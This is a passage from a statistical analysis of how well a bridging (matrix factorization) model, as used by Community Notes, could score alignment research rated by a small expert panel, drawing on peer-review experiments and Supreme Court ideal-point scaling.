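| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

These figures are probably optimistic. The theorem describes the limit in which the table's rows and columns both grow without bound, and in a 40 by 60 table the change around the threshold would be gradual. The calculation also starts from ratings with leniency and quality already removed, whereas a real model has to estimate both from the same 320 ratings.

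*Detection thresholds in very sparse matrix completion* (Bordenave, Coste and Nadakuditi, 2020) shows that randomly missing cells also act as noise, even when every filled cell is exact. For a symmetric table with one product, the paper's method needs more filled cells per row than the kurtosis of the positions, a measure of how much extreme values dominate. The kurtosis is 1 for two equal camps and 3 for normally distributed positions. If positions and leans each take two opposite values, adding this noise to the rule of thumb raises the thresholds from 0.15 to about 0.18 and from 0.28 to about 0.38. Matrix factorization fits only the filled cells, so missing cells may raise its thresholds by less.

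The choice of algorithm also matters. Bordenave and colleagues tested a 2,000-by-3,000 table with an average of 9.7 filled cells per row, close to the eight ratings per expert in the example panel. Ordinary singular value decomposition failed completely because a few rows and columns with more filled cells than the others dominated the result. Two other methods recovered the pattern imperfectly but reliably. A panel can avoid part of this problem by giving every expert the same number of papers, but its table will still have far fewer than 2,000 rows.

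If the division between schools is too weak to detect, a bridging score loses its purpose. With strong enough regularization, the model sets the positions and leans close to zero, and the score becomes a leniency-adjusted average that gives the larger school more weight. With weak regularization, the model subtracts a school effect fitted to noise. The scores look ordinary in both cases, so an organiser should check whether the estimated positions match what is already known about the experts.

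### What a second axis costs

Experts may disagree about research papers along more than one axis. Each extra axis adds a position for every expert and a lean for every paper, which is almost n + m more numbers to determine. It also has its own anchor. A model with d axes has (d + 1)(n + m) − (d + 1)² numbers to determine.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested how many axes the Community Notes data support. They kept only notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten, repeating the filter until every remaining note and rater met these minimums. They then hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the model to the rest with zero to three axes, and compared its predictions with the hidden ratings on X's 0-to-1 scale.

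| Axes | Typical error on X's hidden ratings | Numbers to determine with 40 experts and 60 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | 99 |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 196 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 291 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 384 |

On X, adding a second axis clearly helped, but adding a third hardly did. A panel with 320 ratings could in principle fit two axes to 60 papers, with only 29 ratings to spare. Fitting two axes to 80 papers would need 351 ratings, which is more than the panel has.

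Squaring the errors gives a rough measure of each axis's strength. The first axis lowers the mean squared error from 0.142 to 0.095, so the ratio of camp variance to noise variance is about 0.5. The second lowers it further to 0.084, a ratio of about 0.13. If alignment experts were like X's raters, a panel with 60 papers would easily detect the first division and probably miss the second, whose ratio is just below the 0.15 threshold. Nobody has measured these ratios for alignment experts.

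A small panel would also have trouble telling a real second axis from a false one. Andreou and Sirivianos randomly reshuffled the rating values among the rater-note pairs, which destroyed any real camps, and fitted two axes again. Each fitted axis accounted for half of the variance in the notes' leans, as if both were important, but they didn't improve predictions of hidden ratings at all, which was the only sign that they were false. Even in the real dataset of 55.7 million ratings, the gain from the second axis ranged from 0.015 to 0.030 across five random splits. Hiding 2% of the panel's ratings would leave only six to predict, and hiding each rating in turn would still give only 320 predictions.

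Andreou and Sirivianos also had enough data to learn raters' positions from eight topics and use them to predict ratings on two others, COVID and Ukraine. The second axis improved those predictions, which suggests that it reflects lasting differences between people rather than just labelling certain topics.

They also found two separate camps on the first axis, but only among raters with at least 50 ratings. Among all retained raters, positions formed a single central peak, because regularization pulls the positions of people with few ratings toward zero. An expert with eight ratings would therefore look more moderate than they are.

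Leaving out the second axis may have little effect on bridging scores. Andreou and Sirivianos took the notes that divided raters least on the first axis and sorted them into fifths by how much they divided raters on the second. From the least to the most divisive fifth, average quality fell from 0.793 to 0.581 in the model with one axis and from 0.801 to 0.563 in the model with two. The second axis explained who liked the divisive notes but didn't raise their scores. For a panel of 40, the model should probably have one axis. The organiser should ask experts directly about other disputes when recruiting, since an imbalance on an axis that the model leaves out is unlikely to show in the ratings.

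## How noisy is the score of a single piece of research?

A different handful of experts would have given a paper a different score, and the standard error measures how large such differences typically are. The standard error depends on how many experts rated the paper, how they divide between the schools, how precisely the model estimates their positions, and how noisy a single expert's rating is. Statistical theory accounts for all of these except the noise in a single rating, for which the best evidence comes from conferences where two committees reviewed the same papers.

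### If the raters' positions were known

Suppose the model already knows the general level c and each expert's leniency and position. Subtracting c and b from a rating leaves q + u × v + noise. If we plot these remainders against the raters' positions, the points scatter around a straight line. The slope of the line is the paper's lean, and its height at u = 0 is the paper's quality. Estimating a bridging score therefore means fitting a line and reading off its intercept, which has a textbook variance:

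variance of the estimated q = (σ²/k) × (1 + ū²/s²)

Here k is the number of ratings, ū is the mean position of the paper's raters, and s² is the variance of their positions. In an appendix, Goyal and colleagues give an exact solution for a note's quality and lean. With the penalties set to zero, their solution leads to the same formula.

The term σ²/k is the usual variance of an average. The factor in brackets is how much removing the camp effect multiplies that variance, and it equals 1 when the raters' positions average zero. The table applies the formula to six raters at positions 1 and −1, with σ = 1. The last column shows how often each split would occur if an organiser drew six raters at random from a pool with 20 experts from each school.

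| Split between the schools | ū | s² | Standard error | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–3 | 0 | 1 | 0.41 | 34% |
| 4–2 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 48% |
| 5–1 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 16% |
| 6–0 | 1 | 0 | no estimate | 2% |

Splitting six raters 4–2 loses very little precision, but a 5–1 split gives a score only as precise as one from 3.3 raters in a balanced group. With two schools at 1 and −1, the score is the average of the two schools' averages, so a lone expert on one side has half the weight. Adding experts to the larger side barely helps. Even with an unlimited number, the standard error stays above 0.5, a level that two experts from each school would achieve.

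The raters also need to be on both sides of the anchor. Three raters at 0.5 and three at 1.5 differ enough to show which way the paper leans, but the model has to extend the line past all of them to reach zero. The standard error is then 0.91, more than twice that of the 3–3 split across the anchor.

In practice, the model also has to estimate each rater's leniency. If each expert rates eight of 60 papers in a well-balanced plan, estimating it raises the standard error of a comparison between two papers by about 6%. Errors in the raters' positions, by contrast, bias the score.

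### When the positions are estimates

Let R be the reliability of the estimated positions, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between raters. It equals the squared correlation between estimated and true positions. When R is below 1, the model removes only part of the camp effect. On average, this much stays in the score:

(1 − R) × v × ū

This happens because random errors in the positions flatten the fitted line, so its slope is about Rv instead of v. The line still passes through the raters' mean rating, q + vū, at their mean position, ū. The score is the line's value at position zero, which is about q + (1 − R)vū instead of q.

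For a 4–2 split, a lean of 1 and a reliability of 0.5, the remaining bias is 0.5 × 1 × 0.33, or about 0.17. With a 3–3 split, ū is zero and the bias disappears even if the model estimates the positions poorly. An organiser who knows the experts' schools can therefore remove most of this bias without the model by balancing the schools when assigning papers.

A bias of 0.17 is well below the 4–2 split's standard error of 0.43, so noise is the larger problem for one paper. But adding raters in the same proportions would reduce the noise without changing the bias. With 40 raters from one school and 20 from the other, the standard error would be 0.14, smaller than the bias. The bias also favours a school on every paper for which it supplies most of the raters.

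In the previous section's calculations for 40 experts and 60 papers, the reliability of the estimated positions, R, was about 0.25, 0.72 and 0.86 when camp variance was 0.2, 0.5 and 1 times the noise variance. For a paper with a typical lean and a 4–2 split, the remaining bias is about 0.11σ, 0.07σ and 0.05σ. A strong division between the schools leaves less bias than a mild one because the model can place the experts more accurately. These reliabilities were probably optimistic, so the real biases would be somewhat larger.

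The formula also assumes that errors in the experts' positions are unrelated to the noise in this paper's ratings, which isn't quite true because each expert's rating of this paper is one of the eight that determine their position. If a member of school B gives a school A paper an unexpectedly high mark, the fit moves that expert toward school A. The model then attributes part of that mark to the expert's viewpoint, although the mark may be good evidence that the paper appeals beyond its own school.

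### What regularization does to thinly rated papers

Goyal and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of the penalty on quality. If the model holds a paper's lean fixed and subtracts c, leniency and the camp effect from each rating, the score is:

q = (sum of the adjusted ratings) / (k + λ)

Here λ is the penalty weight. Community Notes sets it to 0.15, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses the same value in its rerun of X's open-source code. At this weight, a note with one rating keeps 87% of its average adjusted rating, and a note with four keeps 96%.

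The penalty has a much larger effect when all the raters are on one side, as with the note that scored only 0.08 after four "helpful" ratings from one camp. If one of the four ratings comes from the other camp instead, the score rises to 0.48, above the 0.40 threshold. The score then depends heavily on that one rater. It falls to zero if they change their rating to "not helpful", but only to 0.32 if one of the other three does.

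A panel of experts would probably need a penalty weight above 0.15. Goyal and colleagues point out that such a penalty is equivalent to assuming that qualities are normally distributed around zero. Under that assumption, the weight that gives the smallest average error is the noise variance divided by the variance of quality. A weight of 0.15 would suit ratings in which the variance of quality was nearly seven times the noise variance. If the two variances were equal, the right weight would be 1, and a paper's score would be 67% of its average adjusted rating with two ratings and 91% with ten.

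Shrinkage can change the ranking when papers have different numbers of ratings. With a shrinkage weight of 1, three ratings averaging 2 points above expectation give a score of 1.5. Eight ratings averaging 1.8 points above expectation give 1.6, so the paper with the lower average ranks higher. This is reasonable, since three high ratings are weaker evidence than eight. But a good paper that few experts chose to read would look mediocre, and a reader who saw only the score couldn't tell whether experts disliked it or few had read it.

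### How quickly scores settle on Community Notes

Goyal and colleagues tested how much a note's score changes as ratings accumulate. They set cutoff dates two days apart through October 2024 and, at each one, fitted the model to all earlier ratings in their data. They then held the raters' leniency and positions fixed and looked at notes that received their first rating in the next two days and eventually had at least 200 ratings.

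They estimated each note's quality from only 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 ratings, either drawn at random or taken in order of arrival. They compared each estimate with the score from a model fitted two days after the window closed, when most of the note's ratings were in. To do this, they rescaled both sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and computed the mean squared difference between them. On this scale, the correlation between the two sets is 1 minus half the mean squared difference.

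| Ratings used | Error, random ratings | Correlation | Error, earliest ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.59 | 1.027 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.468 | 0.77 | 0.663 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.249 | 0.88 | 0.399 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 0.132 | 0.93 | 0.232 | 0.88 |
| 160 | 0.073 | 0.96 | 0.116 | 0.94 |

These figures are for the basic model. The paper's own variant, which gives more weight to raters who track quality, had smaller errors in every row.

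The earliest ratings do worse than randomly chosen ones, perhaps because the first people to rate a note differ from those who come later. An organiser who assigns papers to experts can avoid that problem. But papers in the example panel get 4 to 10 ratings each, so at best they match the first row. A correlation of 0.59 means that scores from 10 ratings account for only about a third of the variation in the later scores.

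A small pool using the same kind of ratings should do worse than this. The frozen positions came from a dataset with tens of millions of ratings, so the errors come mainly from the notes' own ratings. A panel would also have errors in its experts' positions. The benchmark is also the model's own later estimate, which was fitted to most of the ratings the samples came from. As Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, a model that quickly converged on the wrong answer would do well on this test.

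One simulation generated ratings for notes whose true quality was known, keeping the real pattern of who rated which note. The basic model's scores correlated with true quality at 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.90 when 30% of the raters ignored quality and to 0.84 when half did. The notes had an average of 123 ratings each. The simulation drew rater positions from a distribution centred on zero, so it did not test lopsided pools.

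Goyal and colleagues also repeated the October experiment with two axes of disagreement. The error rose from 0.818 to 0.961 with 10 random ratings per note, but barely changed with 80. Estimating a note's lean on both axes from 10 ratings adds more noise to its score.

Single ratings on X contain very little information about a note's quality. The correlations for random ratings are consistent with a noise variance in one rating roughly 12 to 19 times the variance of quality among these notes. An expert who has read a whole paper should give a less noisy rating.

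### How much experts disagree about research

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses an experiment at the 2014 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and their mean scores correlated at 0.55.

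Cortes and Lawrence also fitted a model to the conference's roughly 6,000 review scores, which were on a 10-point scale. The model resembles the bridging formula without the u × v term. The variance was 1.28 for quality that all reviewers recognised, 0.24 for leniency, and 1.27 for opinion particular to one reviewer. The last figure gives a σ of about 1.13 points, almost exactly the standard deviation of quality.

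This estimate is probably too low. It implies that two individual reviews of a paper correlate at 0.50 once leniency is removed. Cortes and Lawrence treat this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees, but that figure is for averages of at least three reviews, and averaging reduces noise. If single reviews correlated at 0.50, averages of three independent reviews would correlate at 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between averages of three implies a correlation of only 0.29 between single reviews.

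Discussion within committees may explain part of the gap. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, points out that reviewers see each other's comments before finalising their scores, which brings the scores closer together. A model fitted to the final scores wrongly treats this convergence as shared recognition of quality.

The 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale, duplicating 882 papers without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of these papers, compared with the 35.1% expected if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the process had been rerun with different reviewers. The correlation between the committees' mean scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586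 afterwards, so discussion barely brought the committees closer together.

Huang calculates from the correlation of 0.586 that a single review has a reliability of about 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers, or 0.32 if it had three. Scores from before the discussion give nearly the same result, so reviewers converging during discussion can't be inflating these figures much.

Data from other conferences point to similar or lower agreement. In *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review*, Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.361 between pairs of reviews at ICLR 2023, another machine-learning conference. At a 2023 neuroscience conference where reviewers rated the impact of short abstracts, the correlation was 0.161. It stayed below 0.19 after adjusting for how each reviewer used the scale, so differences in leniency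 weren't the main cause of the disagreement. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) finds that independent reviewers of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences agree on which of two papers is better 61.0% of the time. If scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34.

Dividing σ by the standard deviation of quality puts these results on one scale:

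| Evidence | Reliability of one review | σ / standard deviation of quality |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, variance model | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| NeurIPS 2014, two committees of three | 0.29 | 1.6 |
| NeurIPS 2021, two committees | 0.26 to 0.32 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| ICLR 2023, pairs of reviews | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| ICLR 2023, most confident reviewers | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| Neuroscience abstracts, 2023 | 0.16 | 2.3 |

A noise-to-quality ratio of about 1.5, in standard deviations, seems a fair starting point for alignment research, though nobody has measured it. The most confident ICLR reviewers agreed with each other more, but only 10% of reviewers were that confident. Huang fitted a model to nine years of ICLR scores and found that quality accounted for between 0.38 and 0.58 of their variance, which implies a ratio of 0.8 to 1.3. But reviewers had already discussed the papers by the time those scores were recorded.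 When Huang checked the model against the 2021 experiment, he couldn't rule out a quality share as low as 0.2, which would mean a ratio of 2.

### How much of the disagreement is really noise

These ratios count every difference between reviewers as noise, including differences that a bridging model would attribute to schools. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reviews earlier research on grant panels and concludes that reviewers often disagree systematically, because they emphasise different aspects of a proposal. If the 2021 reliability of 0.26 is right and camp variance is half the remaining noise variance, as it roughly is on X, removing the camp effect would lower the ratio from 1.7 to about 1.4. That is a useful gain, but most of the disagreement would remain.

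An organiser could measure this remaining noise by giving two matched panels the same papers. *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment* (Bast, 2018) describes a similar design at a conference on algorithms. Two 12-person committees with the same mix of gender, seniority, continent and research topic both reviewed every submission. For alignment research, the two panels would need the same mix of schools of thought.

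Some of what the model treats as noise is important information. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who oversaw the disputed papers why the two committees disagreed. In 48% of the responses, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. But in some cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. If only one of six experts finds a fatal error, averaging dilutes their low mark, so the organiser should read the written comments as well as the scores.

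Precise scores can also be poor predictors of a paper's influence. Among 414 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between review scores and citations seven years later, but they found one among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and citations are a rough measure of influence. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

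### How often two papers come out in the right order

Given an estimate of σ, we can use the variance formula to calculate how often the panel would rank two randomly chosen papers correctly. This table assumes that the 40 experts give 320 ratings, that each paper's raters are balanced between the schools, that every expert's leniency and position are known, and that quality and noise are normally distributed.

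| Papers | Ratings per paper | σ ratio of 1 | σ ratio of 1.5 | σ ratio of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 85% | 80% | 73% |
| 60 | 5.3 | 87% | 82% | 75% |
| 32 | 10 | 90% | 86% | 80% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A real panel would fall below these figures because it would have to estimate each rater's leniency and position, and some papers would have an unbalanced set of raters.

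The averages combine easy and hard comparisons. With 60 papers and a ratio of 1.5, the panel orders two papers correctly more than 98% of the time if their qualities differ by two standard deviations, but only about 71% of the time if they differ by half a standard deviation. Scores from such a panel could separate strong papers from weak ones, but a small difference in score between two good papers would mean little.

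## What can the model say about a new rater or a new piece of research?

The model estimates an expert's position from that expert's ratings, and a paper's quality and lean from the experts who have rated it. It therefore has no ratings to use when an expert first joins the panel or a paper first appears. Designers of recommender systems call both situations a cold start. A new expert gets a default position that can distort the scores of papers, while a new paper has no meaningful score.

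### Why a newcomer looks neutral

Regularization pulls a new rater's position toward zero, which the model treats as neutral. Goyal and colleagues describe this default as both a strength and a vulnerability. Without it, the positions of people with few ratings would be mostly noise. But it also makes a new partisan rater look neutral, so the model attributes their approval to the quality of what they rated.

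Suppose three newcomers from school A approve a paper that leans toward their school, and each approval is 0.5 above the model's prediction. With the newcomers at u = 0, u × v is zero for any lean v, so the paper's lean can't explain their approval. The paper then scores 1.5/(3 + 0.15), or about 0.48, which passes the 0.40 threshold. If the model placed all three at their actual position, u = 1, the paper would score only 0.08, like the note that only one camp rated helpful.

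That calculation sets the newcomers' leniency and positions to zero. If the model also fits those, with this paper as the only evidence, it attributes some of the approval to leniency and moves the three newcomers to only 0.11. The paper's score is then about 0.35, still four times what it would be if the newcomers' actual positions were entered in the model.

On X, new raters join a large pool of established ones. When an expert panel starts, every rater is new, so the model has to estimate their positions from the same few ratings it uses to score the papers. The position of someone who replaces a dropout and rates only two or three papers would be even harder to estimate.

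Goyal and colleagues' variant of the model gives more weight to raters who track quality, but this doesn't solve the problem quickly, because everyone starts with the same weight. To test whether tracking quality is a stable trait, the researchers split each person's ratings in half and measured the trait in each half. The two measurements correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but at only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50. With eight ratings, the measurement would be even less reliable.

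### Why a new paper has no score

Regularization gives an unrated paper a quality of zero, which makes it look average. The paper has no usable score until experts from both sides of the anchor have rated it.

Research produced by AI systems always starts in this state because every output is a new item. The formula has no term for an item's author, so a system's earlier scores don't carry over to its next paper.

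Even X's large pool of raters can't keep up with new notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from the US think tank R Street, examined seven months of data in which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total. Of the AI notes, 18.0% reached "helpful" status, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. Most notes of both kinds never received enough ratings for a verdict. The example panel's 320 ratings would give 64 papers five ratings each, and a productive AI system could quickly use up that capacity.

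### How Community Notes handles cold starts

Community Notes mostly waits for more data. According to the September 2024 version of its *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a note needs at least five ratings before the system computes its status. A person's ratings count in the final scoring only after they have rated at least ten notes with at least five ratings each. Meta's own version, which the company first built on X's open-source algorithm, also requires at least ten ratings per person, according to Meta's *Community Notes*.

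Each of the 40 experts in the example panel gives eight ratings, so the ten-rating rule would exclude all of them, as would the pilot's filter. If each gave ten, the panel would produce 400 ratings, enough for at most 80 papers under the five-rating rule.

Requiring a minimum number of ratings also changes whose opinions count. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* finds that X's most active raters are more polarized and repeatedly rate notes on posts by the same authors. A high minimum may exclude moderate people who rate only occasionally, along with newcomers whose positions are unknown. On an expert panel, it would exclude the experts with the least time to rate.

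X also scores notes in two rounds. After the first, it calculates how often each person's ratings matched a note's final status, counting only ratings given before the person could have known the outcome. It subtracts a penalty for endorsing abusive notes. The second round uses only raters who score at least 0.66 and excludes people whose own notes have done badly.

This filter removes careless raters, but it can also remove people who are right when most of the pool is wrong. An expert with eight countable ratings would have to match the verdict on at least six. Someone who matches it 75% of the time in the long run would fail by chance about a third of the time. On a research panel, the filter would also count against an expert who was the only one to notice a fatal error.

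The LessWrong post *Community Notes by X* explains that X measures uncertainty by running the model several times with extreme ratings from artificial "pseudo-raters". A note counts as "helpful" only if its lowest resulting score passes the threshold, and as "not helpful" only if its highest score is low enough.

A simplified version shows what this would mean for a small panel. Suppose equal numbers of raters from both sides all approve an item, and we add one artificial "not helpful" rating at position zero:

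| Real ratings, all "helpful" | Score without the artificial rating | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

If the lower score had to reach 0.40, a paper would need ten ratings, all favourable. Few papers in a panel would pass, but the organiser could still publish the range beside each score so that readers could tell an unread paper from a mediocre one.

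X also has rules about the mix of raters. Community Notes (2025) describes a way of labeling notes "not helpful" that requires at least three raters from each side. If an organiser drew six experts at random for each paper, only the 34% of papers with a 3–3 split would meet that requirement. Every paper would meet it if the organiser instead assigned three experts from each school.

Under Community Notes' March 2025 documentation, a note that qualifies as helpful waits at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that it will lose that status. That model's inputs include the number of ratings from each side of the axis. When choosing which notes to show raters, Community Notes favours those with good early scores and few ratings. On a small panel, this could keep a paper from getting more ratings after one harsh review. Choosing the next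 rater from the school that has rated the paper least would do more to separate quality from lean.

### Placing a newcomer with a few old papers

An organiser can learn a newcomer's position faster by asking them to rate old papers on which the schools clearly disagree. De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Supernotes* with 42 survey participants, recruited in equal numbers from the left and right, who all rated ten polarizing notes about US politics. They kept the model's existing estimates fixed, estimated each participant's leniency and position from ratings of existing notes, and then used those values to score new notes.

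The number of papers a newcomer needs to rate depends on how strongly those papers lean compared with the noise in a rating. Suppose we already know the papers' qualities and leans, and half lean each way by the same amount. The balance matters because if every paper leaned toward school A, generous experts and school A partisans would give similar marks. After t ratings, the reliability of the newcomer's estimated position is:

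R = tκ / (1 + tκ)

Here κ is camp variance divided by noise variance for the papers the newcomer rates. A paper with twice the usual lean has four times the usual κ. The table shows how many ratings a newcomer needs, rounded up to an even number.

| κ for typical papers | R = 0.8, typical lean | R = 0.8, double lean | R = 0.9, typical lean | R = 0.9, double lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 6 | 46 | 12 |
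| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 4 |

On X, κ is roughly 0.5, so rating ten notes with double the usual lean would give a reliability of about 0.95. A small panel can't choose papers as well because it has to estimate their leans too. In the earlier calculation for 60 papers with κ = 0.5, estimated and true leans correlated at 0.81, so papers that appear to have double the usual lean would actually have about 1.3 times the usual lean on average. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would then take about six ratings of such papers instead of two.

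If newcomers used six of their eight ratings on placement papers, they would have only two left for new research. Asking them which school they belong to takes much less effort. The penalty could then pull a newcomer's position toward that school's average instead of toward zero. If the three newcomers from school A had started at u = 1, the paper they approved would have scored 0.08 instead of 0.48. Experts who fall between schools or refuse to name one would still need to rate some placement papers.

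### Predicting ratings from the text

The organiser could predict a new paper's missing ratings from its text, which the bridging model can't do alone. Goyal and colleagues hid 20% of X's ratings and predicted them with a typical error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they tested only notes and raters that also appeared in the training data.

De and colleagues addressed this with a simulated jury. They trained a neural network on 2.1 million Community Notes ratings, giving it the text of the post and note in numerical form, along with the rater's leniency and position. To score a new note, they sampled raters at random and predicted how likely each was to give each possible rating. They drew one rating per person from those probabilities and fitted the bridging model to the results. Always taking the most likely rating produced too many "helpful" ratings, which would have inflated the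 scores.

They tested the method on notes newer than those in the training data. For individual ratings, it had an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect discrimination. They also checked how often the jury picked the note with the highest actual Community Notes score on a post:

| Notes on the post | Jury picked the best note | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 50% |
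| 3 | 73% | 33% |
| More than 3 | 49% | 25% or less |
| All posts | 70% | about 36% |

This accuracy is useful for a note nobody has rated, but the network needs each rater's position as an input, so it doesn't help with a new rater whose position is unknown. The figures date from 2024 and may understate what current language models can do.

The researchers also had a language model write 100 candidate notes per post and let the jury choose the best. Survey participants preferred the chosen note to a randomly selected candidate 61.5% of the time. But the jury's predicted scores were probably too high. The study included only posts whose chosen note had a predicted score above 0.40, yet those notes averaged 0.32 based on the participants' ratings. The participants may have differed from X's raters, but choosing the highest of 100 predictions also favours candidates whose predictions are too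 high.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) is more recent work by several of the same researchers. It proposes that both humans and language models write notes but only humans decide which ones readers see.

Predicting experts' ratings of research would be much harder. The example panel would produce only 320 ratings, and the network was trained on about 6,500 times as many. A predictor trained on so few might learn little beyond which topics and writing styles the panel likes. It would also repeat the panel's errors, so if every school overrates papers with elaborate experiments, the simulated jury would too. A jury drawn at random would also share the panel's imbalance between schools, unless the organiser drew equal numbers from each.

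Simulating more raters doesn't average out an error in the model's reading of a paper's text, because every simulated rating depends on that same reading. With a noise level of σ = 1, a thousand simulated ratings would appear to give a standard error of about 0.03, but that figure leaves out the shared error. The risk of such an error is especially high for AI-produced research, which may have flaws unlike any in the papers the experts rated.

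A prediction can still be useful if we give it the right weight. If the noise in one expert's rating has a standard deviation 1.5 times that of quality, a prediction that correlates with quality at 0.5 gives about three quarters as much information as one rating. At a correlation of 0.7, it gives about twice as much as one rating. These figures assume that the prediction's errors are independent of the experts' errors, which is unlikely if the predictor learned from the same experts.

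It is safer to use predictions to decide which papers experts should read first. X similarly limits its confidence model, which can delay a "helpful" label by at most 180 minutes, while the ratings still determine the final status.

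## Have small panels been scaled successfully in other fields?

Scaling means placing people or things on a numerical axis using votes or ratings. Several fields have done this by fitting similar models to panels no bigger than the 40 experts in the example. Political scientists have scaled courts of nine judges and countries rated by about five experts each, and mathematicians have calibrated a grant panel of eleven. Some of these projects worked well, but none had to estimate both a quality and a lean for every item from as few as eight ratings per person.

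### Nine judges who vote on the same cases

The clearest success is the scaling of US Supreme Court justices. *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Martin and Quinn, 2002) used 3,450 cases on which the justices disagreed to place the 29 who served between 1953 and 1999 on an axis from liberal to conservative. At most nine justices vote on a case, so a table with a row for each justice and a column for each case is at most 31% full, but the part for any single term is nearly complete.

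In their model, a justice votes to reverse the lower court's decision if this sum is above zero:

α + βθ + noise

Here θ is the justice's position, α is the case's general pull toward reversal, and β measures which side the case appeals to and how strongly. This model has the same form as the bridging formula's q + u × v + noise, with no term for leniency. The published Martin-Quinn scores have since grown to cover the terms from 1937 to 2021.

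The model placed justices with long careers very precisely. Byron White's estimated position was 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.04, on a scale where the justices ranged from −6.7 to 3.9. Robert Jackson died in 1954, so the data include only one of his terms. His 95% interval ran from 0.14 to 1.68, which contains the estimated positions of 14 of the other 28 justices. Every term in the data had at least 40 disputed cases, although Jackson may not have voted on all of them. A rating on a 10-point scale gives more information than a yes-or-no vote, but an expert who rates eight papers gives far fewer ratings than a justice casts votes in a term.

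As a check, Martin and Quinn compared the positions with how often each justice voted liberally in four areas of law. The correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 in absolute value, compared with 0.33 to 0.63 for an older measure based on newspaper editorials from the time of each justice's appointment. The comparison is biased towards the model, because the voting percentages come largely from the same votes used to fit it. Still, it shows that one axis can account for much of the justices' behaviour across quite different subjects.

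Martin and Quinn, however, wanted to locate judges rather than score cases. They estimated the case parameters, α and β, as a means of getting the judges' positions, θ, so their results don't show how accurately the model scores a case. They also dropped every unanimous case, since those give no information about who stands where. But for a bridging score, an item that everyone endorses is the best possible result. Numerical ratings make such items usable, because a paper that everyone rates 9 differs from one that everyone rates 6, but we can't learn from the court's record how well that works.

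Like other models of political votes, Martin and Quinn's needed outside information to establish which end of its axis was left and which was right. They entered rough starting positions for nine well-known justices, such as −3 for William Douglas and 2.5 for Clarence Thomas. They also let each justice's position change from term to term. Harry Blackmun, for example, began well right of centre and retired well left of it. Alignment researchers change their minds too, but eight ratings per expert would be far too few to detect it.

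Even an unlimited number of cases would not remove every error. Each new case adds an α and a β, which must be estimated from at most nine votes. Errors in these estimates carry over into the justices' estimated positions and may not shrink as cases accumulate. Statisticians call this the incidental parameters problem. *Small chamber ideal point estimation* (Peress, 2009) presents an estimator that avoids the problem and did better than conventional ones in simulations of small chambers. A common way to reduce the problem is to average over the plausible values of each item's parameters instead of estimating each one. This helps to locate the raters, but a bridging score is itself one of the item's parameters, so its precision still depends on how many people rated that item.

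### Why nine judges can be easier than forty experts

A full court that decides 70 disputed cases in a term casts 630 votes from which to estimate 147 numbers, or 4.3 votes for each. The example panel, covering 60 papers, has 320 ratings from which to estimate 196 numbers, or 1.6 ratings for each. Every pair of justices has 70 cases in common, while two experts who each rate eight of the 60 papers have about one paper in common.

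Under the earlier rule of thumb, a division between camps is detectable among nine justices who all vote on the same 70 cases if camp variance exceeds about 0.04 times the noise variance. For 40 experts and 60 papers, the threshold is 0.15 times the noise variance, even though the panel has more than four times as many people. The comparison is rough, partly because yes-or-no votes contain less information than ratings.

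The panel could imitate a court by having all 40 experts rate the same eight papers. It would still collect 320 ratings, and the threshold would fall to about 0.06. The organiser would know much more about how the experts divide, but would have scores for only eight papers.

Psychologists have long debated the related question of how many people they need for factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying traits behind people's answers to many questions. Textbooks used to recommend a minimum sample, often of 100 people or more, but simulations have since shown that no single minimum suits every study. Fewer than 50 people can be enough if one trait explains most of the variation in the answers to a long list of questions, but several hundred may be necessary when the traits are weak and each affects only a few questions.

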